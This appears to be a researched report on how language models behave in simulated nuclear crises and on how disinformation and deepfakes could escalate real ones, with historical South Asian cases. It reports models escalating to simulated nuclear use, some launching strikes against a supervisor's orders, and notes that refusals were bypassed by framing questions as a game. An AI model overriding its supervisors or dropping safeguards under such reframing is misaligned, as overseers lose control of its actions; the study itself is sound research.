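In a game against Gemini, Claude noted that its intelligence on the opponent had significant gaps and that acting on it might start the war it was trying to avoid. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions, and it eventually won. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn. By then GPT-5.2 had issued three final nuclear warnings and begun to use nuclear weapons, and Gemini treated this as proof that the attack it had been warned about was coming. But GPT-5.2 had received the same unfounded warning about Gemini,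 so both sides had a reason to act in ways that seemed to confirm it.

Gemini also made the opposite mistake in the regime-survival game. It dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as bluffs and predicted a conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign that an accident turned into all-out war. These examples come from single games, so they show only that such errors can happen.

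### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, compares eight models by asking each what a state should do in the same 151 situations, written by specialists in international relations. About half of the situations (76) concern escalation in a crisis or war. The rest deal with arms control and with whether states should acquire nuclear weapons or stop others from doing so.

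In one escalation scenario, China has used conventional weapons to destroy half of the American nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The researchers put each of the nine nuclear-armed states in the role of decision-maker and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They asked every version five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers in total. The results for escalation were:

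| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

Each model chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of its answers. Two of the five options were nuclear, so picking at random would have given 40 percent. Most models chose no escalation more often than any other option, and every model chose it at least 32 percent of the time.

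Across all models, only 43 percent of escalation prompts produced the same recommendation in all five runs. Some differences were minor, such as a conventional threat in one run and a conventional attack in the next. But for 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

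Changing the country also made a large difference. With North Korea as the decision-maker, 31 percent of answers were nuclear, compared with 10 percent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because nuclear doctrines differ between countries. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The added sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike had less effect. They significantly raised the share of nuclear answers for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

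The language of the question can also affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave models the same history of a fictional contest over a resource called "oranium" in different languages and had them choose a level of pressure. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. These refusals are a weak safeguard if calling the question a game is enough to get around them.

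The launch rates in Touchent's experiment are harder to interpret than the difference between languages. Only one side had nuclear weapons, and using them won the game, so a launch carried no penalty under the rules. But the strategic situation was the same in every language, so a reliable adviser should have given the same answer in each.

### Why the two main studies differ

Payne's tournament and the benchmark both tested GPT-5.2. The model reached the "tactical use" level in 64 percent of its tournament games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its benchmark answers. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

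Payne counted games, and a game contains many decisions. His averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions for the two players together. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

A small rate per decision can therefore produce a large rate per game. Payne lists 28 actions at 450 or higher that had a following turn, and the final turns of the 21 games could add at most 42 more. Actions at that level, some of which were threats, therefore made up roughly 4 to 11 percent of all decisions. The benchmark's figure for nuclear use is under 2 percent. The models in the tournament were still more aggressive than those in the benchmark, but the difference is far smaller than comparing 95 percent with 2 percent suggests.

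Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the task. Payne's models played national leaders with reputations to defend, one of whom he described as unpredictable and tolerant of high risks. Their opponents escalated against them, and they could lose. In the benchmark, a model advised on a single situation, with no opponent and no next turn. The tournament is more useful for studying how a crisis can build up, while the benchmark is better for measuring how often a model gives a particular answer, because it repeats each question and varies one thing at a time.

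### Can users make the models more cautious?

Elbaum and Panter tried two simple ways to make a model escalate less. One was to lower its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They used the peaceful starting scenario from Rivera and colleagues and a small model, Mistral-7B, which they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack and ran the game ten times for each version.

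| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Told to balance objectives against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Told to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to think about de-escalation worked best. It also eliminated nuclear actions, although these were already rare, at about six in some 2,500 actions. The countries still became more aggressive over the 14 days, but less so, with an average score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without the instruction.

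Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The reductions in escalation are large, but results from one small model in one peaceful starting scenario are not enough to support that conclusion. Their score also measures only escalation, not whether the country achieved its aims. A model that gave in to every demand would therefore score very well, even though it would be useless to a leader who needed to deter an attack.

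Lowering the temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is good. In the benchmark, DeepSeek gave inconsistent answers to most escalation prompts at a temperature of 1. A lower temperature would probably hide that inconsistency, and an officer might then mistake a consistent answer for a confident one.

If 50 words about de-escalation can more than halve a model's escalation score, other words can probably raise it. Payne's frightening scenarios may have had that effect. In a real crisis, a tired officer might add such words to a prompt by truthfully writing that time is running out.

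### What this means for a model used as an adviser

These experiments are artificial, and the players felt nothing like the fear of a leader in a nuclear crisis, so the results should not be used to predict how often AI would start a war. The artificial setting is a weaker reason to ignore large changes within an experiment, because a model that changes its recommendation when someone repeats the question has a fault that a realistic scenario would not fix.

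A more serious weakness is that neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people face the same choices. Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, but real leaders knew that real people would die. A fairer comparison would be with people playing his game under his rules, some of whom might also have used nuclear weapons to avoid losing. Experts might also give different answers when asked the same question five times.

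The tested models also go out of date within months. Newer ones may be better or worse, and comparing the studies cannot reveal a trend because the games changed along with the models. Progress may not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues (2025), cited by Fujimoto and Benz, tested 12 models newer than those in Rivera's study and found that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

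Nobody in this debate proposes letting a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia, that have said in some form that people will stay in control. Schwartz and Horowitz do not count Russia. But a promise about the final decision does not cover a model that drafts the list of options or summarises what the enemy seems to want.

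In that role, a model could mislead by leaving out options. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which would have counted as a concession in Payne's game. A president relying on a model that never proposed concessions might not notice they were missing. The benchmark is more encouraging, since its models often chose restraint when it was offered as an option. It therefore seems sensible for people to decide which options a model must consider, and to include concessions.

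A model's account of the enemy's intentions needs even more caution. If a Chinese missile unit moved by mistake and a model described the move as deliberate, as Payne's models did after accidents, an American officer might believe it because of automation bias. The officer would do better to ask the model for innocent explanations as well, and check them against evidence from other sources.

Officers could also repeat a question several times, change the names of the countries, and remove any mention of a deadline, to see whether the recommendation changes. A president facing a missile warning would not have time for this, so most of the testing would have to happen beforehand. Jensen and colleagues want evaluators to test each system as its users will run it, with the same instructions, documents and tools. They also want experiments on whether a model's advice changes what people decide,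 which none of these simulations measured.

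## How could a third party's false information start a nuclear crisis?

A third party could start a nuclear crisis by making one nuclear-armed state believe that another was about to attack it. Even if the lie only led the deceived state to put its forces on alert, the rival would see a real alert and might respond with one of its own. Most false reports would fail well before that point because governments can check them against their own sensors and secret sources, but those checks are weakest when leaders already expect an attack.

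### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party causes two other states to fight each other. Cold War strategists took the name from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction and is left unchanged. According to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, they mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) found a version of this in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, Egypt bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia.

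Many specialists thought it unworkable for a third party to set off a nuclear war between two states, partly because a terrorist group was unlikely to get a nuclear weapon. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that this obstacle matters less now because a group that can make one nuclear-armed state misread another does not need its own weapon.

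A state might spread false information to make two rivals exhaust each other, and a group with an apocalyptic ideology might do so because it wants the war itself. Technology for Global Security's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019), which reports on an expert workshop, says that some people, organisations and even states may use social media to try to provoke nuclear attacks on their enemies. Others spread false stories for money, like the Macedonian entrepreneurs mentioned in *Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020), who profited from fake news about Hillary Clinton. Someone like that might make up a story about a missile launch to attract readers, without considering who else would believe it.

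However, few states would benefit from a nuclear war. A neighbour of India and Pakistan, for example, could hardly expect to escape a nuclear war between them unharmed. A limited deception that goes further than its author intended therefore seems more likely than a deliberate plot to start a nuclear war.

Such a plot would work only if the victim blamed the wrong state. The Modern War Institute article describes a "double-sided" attack, in which a third party strikes two rivals at once and each blames the other. It also suggests that leaders in a crisis would be less careful about checking who was responsible, because they would already assume the worst of their opponent.

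Analysts can refute a forged report without finding the forger. If a fake satellite image shows Pakistani missile launchers leaving their base, Indian analysts can check whether the launchers are still there. A cyberattack is harder to resolve because the attack is real and the victim still has to find out who carried it out.

Many of the people who spread a false report believe it. Misinformation is any false information, while disinformation is false information spread to deceive, so a lie stops being disinformation when someone who believes it repeats it. Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, writes that people who spread a state's false story, "witting or unwitting", lend it credibility and make it easier for the state to deny responsibility. She describes a self-described cardiologist who claimed in 2018 that a photograph of two child victims of a Syrian gas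 attack was fake. People retweeted the claim 12,569 times in less than a week. He admitted his mistake two days after making the claim, but people retweeted the correction only 43 times.

A sincere witness may be especially hard for an analyst to dismiss, because a common way to judge a source is to ask whether it has a reason to lie. Governments can also come to believe their own stories. Jablanski and her co-authors cite research by Jeffrey Lewis on how Russian arms-control negotiators came to believe a false Russian claim that Washington could use its missile-defence sites in Poland and Romania for a nuclear strike on Russia's leaders.

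### From a fabricated image to a real alert

Suppose that a group wants India and Pakistan to fight, and that it acts just after a terrorist attack has raised tensions between them. The chain could run as follows:

1. The group fabricates a satellite image of Pakistani mobile launchers leaving their base.
2. A retired Indian officer shares it in good faith, and a news site cites him as an expert.
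3. The story reaches an intelligence analyst, a minister and the public.
4. All of them already thought that Pakistan might attack, and now they think it more likely.
5. As a precaution, India moves some of its own missiles out of their bases.
6. Pakistan detects the movement and sends out its launchers.
7. Indian satellites photograph Pakistani launchers outside their base.

By the last step, the false report has come true. Before step 5, India could have ended the matter by checking the base or calling Islamabad. After that, proving that the first image was forged would not be enough, because each side would have real evidence that the other was preparing.

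Both governments would then have to stand down, and neither would want to go first. Schelling called this the problem of "synchronized relaxation". Two states on high alert may deter each other, but each is well placed to attack if the other relaxes too early. He also thought that misunderstandings and false alarms were more likely during such an alert, and that leaders were more likely to take them seriously.

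Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." In his view, an accident, a false alarm or a third party's mischief could hurry leaders into a full-scale war only if they saw a great advantage in striking first. A state whose weapons would survive an attack can wait, and if its rival knows this, the rival has less reason to fear a hasty strike and can wait too. A forged image is therefore more dangerous between two states that each fear their weapons would be destroyed before launch.

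The Modern War Institute article describes a shorter chain of events, in which false reports of moving launchers lead directly to a pre-emptive strike. That seems less likely, because a government would risk nuclear retaliation over something it could not verify. Putting forces on alert is a much easier decision because it looks prudent. The article also includes a better outcome, in which software detects the forgery or the accused state uses a private channel to show that the report is false.

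AI has made the first step cheaper. Language models produce new text in enormous volumes and need little expertise, which widens the range of people who could try such a deception, as Herbert Lin of Stanford University writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*. Volume could make up for a low success rate. As an illustration, suppose that only one false report in 1,000 leads to an alert, and that 500 reports circulate during a crisis. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one alert is:

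1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

In practice the forgeries would not be independent. Analysts who had caught fifty would look harder at the next one, so the true chance could be much lower. But they might also start to doubt genuine images.

### Four ways in

A false report could enter the chain at several points. The times below are rough estimates, not measurements:

| Entry point | Access it needs | How quickly it could act | Main check |
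|---|---|---|---|
| A leader's phone and media | A post that the leader or an adviser sees | Minutes | Advisers and intelligence briefings |
| Intelligence from open sources | Public material that analysts collect | Minutes to hours | Comparison with secret sources |
| Public pressure | A large audience | Hours to days | Official denials; a leader willing to resist |
| Data fed to military systems | A way into a protected network, or an insider | Seconds once inside | Network security; independent sensors |

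Deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or sound recordings fabricated or altered with AI, can reach a leader's phone without going through most of the people who would normally check them. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) notes that President Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes. Because a president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, Dumbacher, a nuclear-security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that deceiving him for even a few minutes could be disastrous.

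A deepfake alone probably would not lead to a launch order. The president would have to contact the Pentagon, where officers could tell him that no sensor had detected an attack. Dumbacher's other examples are more plausible. She suggests that a deepfake could make an American leader mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally. In both cases, sensors would detect real weapons, so their data could not disprove the false claim about the other side's intentions.

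Some leaders are easier to reach this way than others. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020), in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, wrote during Trump's first term that he seemed to have little interest in intelligence, while Vladimir Putin reportedly consumed little information except what his intelligence agencies gave him. A public post might be enough to mislead a leader who pays little attention to intelligence, but to mislead one who relies on it, a deceiver would have to get the story past his agencies or find an agency that wanted to believe it.

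Analysts read public posts and foreign news because these often contain real evidence. Dumbacher writes that if the American warning system detected a threat, officials trying to verify it might check social media for context and eyewitness accounts. The workshop report describes how a post, combined with other signs, could then "tip" an assessment from no attack to a possible one. Analysts can guard against this by tracing where each item came from. The US agency that analyses satellite imagery adds a notice to reports that contain machine-generated material, but the notice covers only the agency's own use of AI, and a forger would leave it out.

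Public pressure can influence even a leader who knows that a story is false. Hersman argues that if voters believe the story, a leader who looks weak might act too early or resist a response that is needed. Denying the story is harder when the proof is a satellite picture that the government wants to keep secret. Jablanski and colleagues cite Kelly Greenhill's argument that rumours and propaganda can also draw leaders into public threats that are difficult to take back.

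Planting false data inside a military system would be the most direct deception and probably the hardest to achieve. According to the Modern War Institute article, less sophisticated groups lack the means to attack early-warning satellites and radars, although AI is likely to lower that barrier. The test data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 were convincing, but officers discovered they were false by checking sensor data that had arrived by another route. An intruder would have to falsify the data on both routes, or act when one was out of service.

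The easiest entry points to reach are therefore the least likely to cause a launch on their own. False information introduced there changes what leaders expect, so a later, separate warning looks more believable.

### Haste, pressure and delay

Writers on this subject agree that false information could make a crisis worse, but they emphasise different ways this could happen. Hersman mainly argues that a crisis could jump suddenly from propaganda and cyberattacks to a nuclear confrontation. People usually picture escalation as a ladder, and the strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs. Hersman instead compares the jump to passing through a wormhole, a shortcut between distant points in space.

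Hersman connects this with an older idea, the stability-instability paradox. If two states both know that a nuclear war would destroy them, they may feel safe enough to fight each other in smaller ways. During the Cold War, nuclear rivals mostly did this through allies and armed groups in other countries. Disinformation instead reaches the rival's own population and leaders. Hersman suggests that this could make a government fear for its survival and so raise the risk of a nuclear crisis, even as conventional war became less likely.

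The term "wormhole" describes well how sudden escalation might feel to leaders, but it does not explain why the jump happens. In the example of India and Pakistan, the crisis moved through ordinary steps, and someone could have stopped it at each one. It would look like a jump mainly because the first steps happened out of sight.

Hersman also describes three ways false stories could affect a decision. A story could be so convincing that leaders act before anyone exposes it, which she calls a "fake-out". It could create public pressure on leaders who are not deceived. Or many contradictory stories could leave officials unable to decide. Contradictory stories do not always have this effect. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, researchers at King's College London counted 138 contradictory narratives in two Russian state media outlets within four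 weeks, but Britain still persuaded its allies to join it in expelling more than 150 Russian diplomats.

*Three Tweets to Midnight*, the 2020 book with the chapters by Jablanski, Ven Bruusgaard and their co-authors, focuses more on pressure and overload. Its opening chapter considers how the Cuban missile crisis might have unfolded with social media. President Kennedy and his advisers deliberated for six days before they told the public about the Soviet missiles, and two leading newspapers agreed to delay their stories. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both reacted aggressively at first but later came to prefer caution. If pictures of the missiles had been all over the internet and officials had been leaking invasion plans, Kennedy might have had to commit to a course of action sooner.

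Jablanski and colleagues connect this with people's tendency to rely on fast, intuitive judgments under time pressure, a habit that social media also encourage. But more public information could also have prevented the crisis. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr think a repeat of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis is less likely today because satellites would probably detect a similar missile deployment earlier. They are less optimistic about identifying intentions, which satellite images can't show.

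By March 2026, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an issue on disinformation, concern had shifted to the volume and realism of AI-generated material. The issue's *Introduction* quotes Lin's warning that AI could overload analysts and shorten the time for decisions (Drollette, 2026). Lin's essay presents three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one that begins with a NATO exercise (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Such scenarios can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how likely it is.

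### Evidence on spreading and on deciding

The numbers in these accounts mostly measure how false stories spread. Hersman cites a 2018 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of rumours on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Users were 70 percent more likely to retweet falsehoods than true stories, even after the researchers adjusted for each account's age, activity and following. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false ones routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

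Kate Starbird's study in *Three Tweets to Midnight* mapped about 1.35 million tweets about NATO from some 513,000 sources, three-quarters of them retweets. Official Russian and pro-Russian accounts had mixed with Trump supporters and left-wing critics of NATO, and amplified their posts. This is good evidence that a state can work through people who sincerely hold their views.

Neither study was an experiment on crisis decisions. Someone who retweets a story may not believe it, and an intelligence analyst has more to check it against than a Twitter user. The evidence from former officials is more directly relevant but weaker, because it is informed opinion rather than a measured effect. Sylvia Mishra's article for the European Leadership Network describes a workshop exercise in which former senior decision-makers discussed the deliberate use of deepfakes. They thought fakes would make it harder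 to identify the key facts under time pressure and to reach a decision.

A proper test would give a false report to randomly chosen participants and compare their decisions with those of the others. It would need more people than a workshop can hold. If 10 percent of participants would order an alert without the false report and 20 percent with it, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

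In Payne's First Strike scenario, both players received the same unfounded warning, which is close to a double-sided deception, but the players were language models. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr ended their chapter by calling for more research on how the information environment affects decisions about war and peace.

### Why most false reports should fail

Governments learn whether missiles are in the air from satellites, radars, intercepted messages and agents, not from the internet. A stranger who posts a convincing video controls none of these sources. The workshop report notes that nuclear commanders used to rely almost entirely on official, classified systems during a crisis, which insulated them from public rumours. Its participants assumed that social media would matter only "at the margin" and that no commander would act on posts alone, though the report says this assumption might be wrong.

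Leaders and their staff are also used to rumours. Jablanski and colleagues concede that propaganda may change few minds and mostly harden existing views. A president who thinks that China wants to avoid war would probably dismiss a video of a Chinese general announcing an attack.

False information may also slow leaders down, which is usually the safest outcome if the supposed attack is not real. A deceiver who floods a government with contradictory stories might therefore prevent the hasty response that another deceiver wanted. The delay could help after a false warning of a launch, but it would help less in a crisis that lasts for days, because the contradictory stories would also delay a denial or an offer to negotiate.

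These are good reasons to expect nearly all forgeries to fail, but they are less convincing in a severe crisis, partly because people more readily accept claims that fit what they already believe. A leader who expects peace will tend to doubt a forged sign of attack, but in a severe crisis a leader may already expect war. As the Bayes calculation showed, even a flawless reasoner will trust a false alarm if their starting estimate of the chance of an attack is too high, and a forgery can raise that estimate without mentioning a launch.

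Secret sources help only the states that have them. North Korea has no long-range sensors, so its first sign of approaching American bombers might be a post on social media, as Technology for Global Security points out. Even a well-equipped state can lose sensors in a war, or receive several reports based on the same forged image and think they confirm each other independently.

The hardest forgeries to catch would probably be mostly true. For example, someone could attach an invented order to a real photograph of a military exercise. Satellites could confirm the location, the date and the weapons in the photograph, but not the order.

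Scepticism is also risky, because a government that has learned to distrust images may reject genuine ones. *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*, in The Cairo Review, describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss inconvenient evidence as fake. In a nuclear crisis, the same distrust could harm people who are telling the truth. Pakistan might answer the forged satellite image with live video of its launchers parked at their base, and India might reasonably take the video for another fake. A private assurance might also fail to convince India. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr warn that governments' strategic use of denials could undermine trust in diplomatic messages. India would have to wait for its own satellites to photograph the base, while its generals asked for permission to move their missiles.

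## Has false information already affected nuclear-armed states in a crisis?

False information has reached the leaders of nuclear-armed states, and at least once it led to a military alert during a crisis. In November 2008 a man posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistani fighter jets flew armed patrols near the capital. In later cases, false information prompted a minister to issue a nuclear warning, frightened the public and fooled news outlets. No public evidence links any of these cases to a nuclear weapons alert. Useful points of comparison are who made the false information, whom it reached, what decision it changed, how long the correction took and how good the evidence is.

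### The call to President Zardari

On 26 November 2008, ten gunmen from Pakistan began an attack on Mumbai that left 174 people dead. Late on 28 November, a caller who introduced himself as Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, reached Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. The caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory tone and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against those behind the attack.

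Dawn, the Pakistani newspaper that broke the story, reported that Zardari's staff had a procedure for such calls. They were supposed to write down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the diplomatic mission and then call back. Because tension was so high, senior staff skipped these steps and put the caller through.

Over the next 24 hours, Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert, and its jets patrolled with live ammunition. The government sent the air force chief's plane to Delhi to fetch the foreign minister, who was already booked on a commercial flight that evening. A security official told journalists that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Taipei Times (2008) reported that a diplomat who knew of the exchanges confirmed Dawn's story.

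The alert is well documented, but it is harder to say how much of it the call caused, because Pakistan's leaders already feared an Indian attack. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) quotes the country's national security adviser at the time, who recalled that they put the chance of Indian military action at 50 to 60 percent. In December the real Mukherjee said a military option remained open, and Pakistan's air force again sent patrols over several major cities, roughly the same response as to the hoax a few weeks earlier.

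Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, telephoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the threat, and he told her he hadn't. The tension had eased by late on 29 November, about a day after the call. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked American cables, reports that an Indian foreign ministry official still told the US embassy on 1 December that Mukherjee had called Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her that day, and she corrected herself on 3 December. The American ambassador suspected that she had seen talking points prepared for Mukherjee in case Zardari phoned, and had assumed that the two men had spoken.

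Pakistan's government defended its staff for longer. On 6 December, Information Minister Sherry Rehman insisted that officials had verified and cross-checked the call, Dawn reported. She also said it had come from an official Indian foreign ministry number, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008).

Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* gave a possible explanation for that number a year later. Unnamed investigators said the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a Pakistani militant jailed over the killing of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and that he had a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card. They said he first rang Mukherjee's office claiming to be Zardari, and that the call Pakistan traced to the Indian ministry was Indian officials checking this claim. If so, India's attempt to verify the first call made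 the hoax look more authentic.

The explanation fits the known facts well, and Yusuf and Zeb accept that a jailed militant made the call. But it depends on anonymous sources, and published accounts disagree about which prison he was in. Investigators claimed that he also got through to the army chief, which the army's spokesman found unbelievable.

### A threat to Israel and an order to evacuate

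No physical danger has been documented in the next case, but the false report is more clearly linked to the leader's response. On 20 December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented threat by Moshe Yaalon to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent troops to Syria. The article called him Israel's defence minister, although he had resigned in May, as Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel* points out. The AWD article's first paragraph also contradicted its headline, according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016).

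Late on 23 December Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter: "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry answered within a day that Yaalon had never made the statement (Egypt Independent). Asif later deleted his tweet, according to *Fake News, Real Consequences*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

Asif had time to check the article, which had been online for three days. A former Pakistani ambassador complained in The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* that Asif could have telephoned his own foreign ministry. Pakistan and Israel were not in a military confrontation, so Israel had little reason to treat his tweet as preparation for an attack. The tweet would have been more alarming if he had addressed it to India after a terrorist attack.

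In September 2017, false text messages and Facebook posts told American troops' families and non-essential civilian staff in South Korea that the US military had ordered a real evacuation. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon on 3 September, and on 19 September President Trump had told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" the country. The American command in South Korea announced on 21 September that it had issued no such order and that counterintelligence officers were investigating. Nobody has publicly identified the sender.

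There is no public evidence of a mass departure or of a North Korean response. But North Korea could have seen families leaving and concluded that the United States was preparing to attack. The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *Fear* (2018) that a senior North Korean official used intermediaries that December to warn that his government would interpret an evacuation this way.

### Fabricated videos in May 2025

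India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck nine sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and both sides then used drones and missiles until a ceasefire on 10 May. *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes the disinformation and misinformation in both social and traditional media as exceptional.

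In one fabricated video, Pakistan's military spokesman (DG ISPR), Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighters. The video's makers, who have not been publicly identified, added a false soundtrack to footage of a real news conference held on 8 May. Several Indian social media accounts shared it, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. Some news outlets reported the admission as fact and later deleted their stories, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*.

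Fact-checkers in both India and Pakistan concluded that the video was fake. Chatterjee (2025), in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, reported for the Indian site BOOM that the voice was AI-generated and did not match the lip movements. The article appeared early in the afternoon of 9 May, less than a day after the news conference. In Pakistan, Soch Fact Check ran the audio through detection software, which also flagged it as fake. Nobody has produced evidence that the video influenced an Indian or Pakistani commander, and Pakistan's air force knew how many of its aircraft had returned.

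Official secrecy probably made such videos more believable. India would neither confirm nor deny that it had lost aircraft, although the Stimson Center found evidence that Pakistan had brought down up to four. More fakes about the losses appeared after the fighting. In August, a deepfake showed India's air chief admitting to the loss of six jets and a drone, which the Indian government's fact-check unit said was fake (The Week, *Did India lose 6 jets and a Heron UAV during Operation Sindoor?*, 2025). In December, someone added fake audio to a speech by Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, so that he seemed to admit that the army had lied about shooting down Indian jets (Soch Fact Check).

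### False reports of attacks

Other false reports were about attacks that never happened. South Asian Voices describes a student in New Delhi who panicked when television channels reported a Pakistani strike on her home town of Sopore, in Kashmir. In Pakistan, footage of a supposed Indian naval attack on Karachi's port frightened people in Karachi and Peshawar. These anecdotes are about civilians, but Pakistan's navy did not need social media to find out whether Karachi had been attacked.

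False statements by a government about its own actions may have mattered more. The Stimson Center judges that Pakistan sent drones against India on the night of 7 May and again the next night, but Pakistani spokesmen denied it. On the morning of 8 May, India attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan and said it was responding in the same way and with the same intensity. The Indian attack looked like an unprovoked second attack to Pakistanis who believed the denial. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that their government should already have hit back. This is the best evidence from the four days that a false claim added to the pressure for escalation, though it does not show that the pressure changed an order.

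An official denial can also calm a crisis. In September 2016 India announced that its special forces had raided Pakistani-held Kashmir, and Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place. It is still unclear which government was telling the truth. Yusuf and Zeb credit Pakistan's denial with preventing a crisis, because Pakistanis might have demanded retaliation if they had believed the raid happened.

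At about 1:45 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May 2025, Pakistan's chief military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that all landed in India, five of them on the city of Amritsar. The Stimson Center found no evidence of this and offers two possible explanations. Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attacks, which by India's account began at around that time. Or Pakistani officers may have seen signs of an imminent Indian attack and misread them. India did attack about 45 minutes after the announcement, hitting the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad with missiles.

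If the second explanation is correct, this was a false report that began inside the military, as in the warning-system failures of the Cold War. The public record is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### The rumour of a strike on a nuclear site

On 10 May India struck several targets, including the air base at Sargodha. The base is about eight kilometres from the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is widely believed to store nuclear weapons. Rumours soon spread that India had hit the storage site and caused a radiation leak. At a briefing on 12 May, a journalist asked Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, about the rumours. He replied, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there."

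The next day, a poorly forged memo appeared on X in which Pakistan's government seemed to confirm a radiation leak. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* lists misspellings such as "Confidental", an impossible time of "24-55 hours" and an issuing agency with no public record. The memo also named the radioactive source as indium-192, apparently a mistake for iridium-192, which hospitals use. *'Confidential' Memo Does NOT Prove Radiation Leak In Northern Pakistan* (Malashenko, 2025) found no announcement of a leak on the website of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the memo claimed Pakistan had informed. Verified accounts on X shared the memo anyway, and the Indian website OpIndia published an article about it while conceding that it might be fake.

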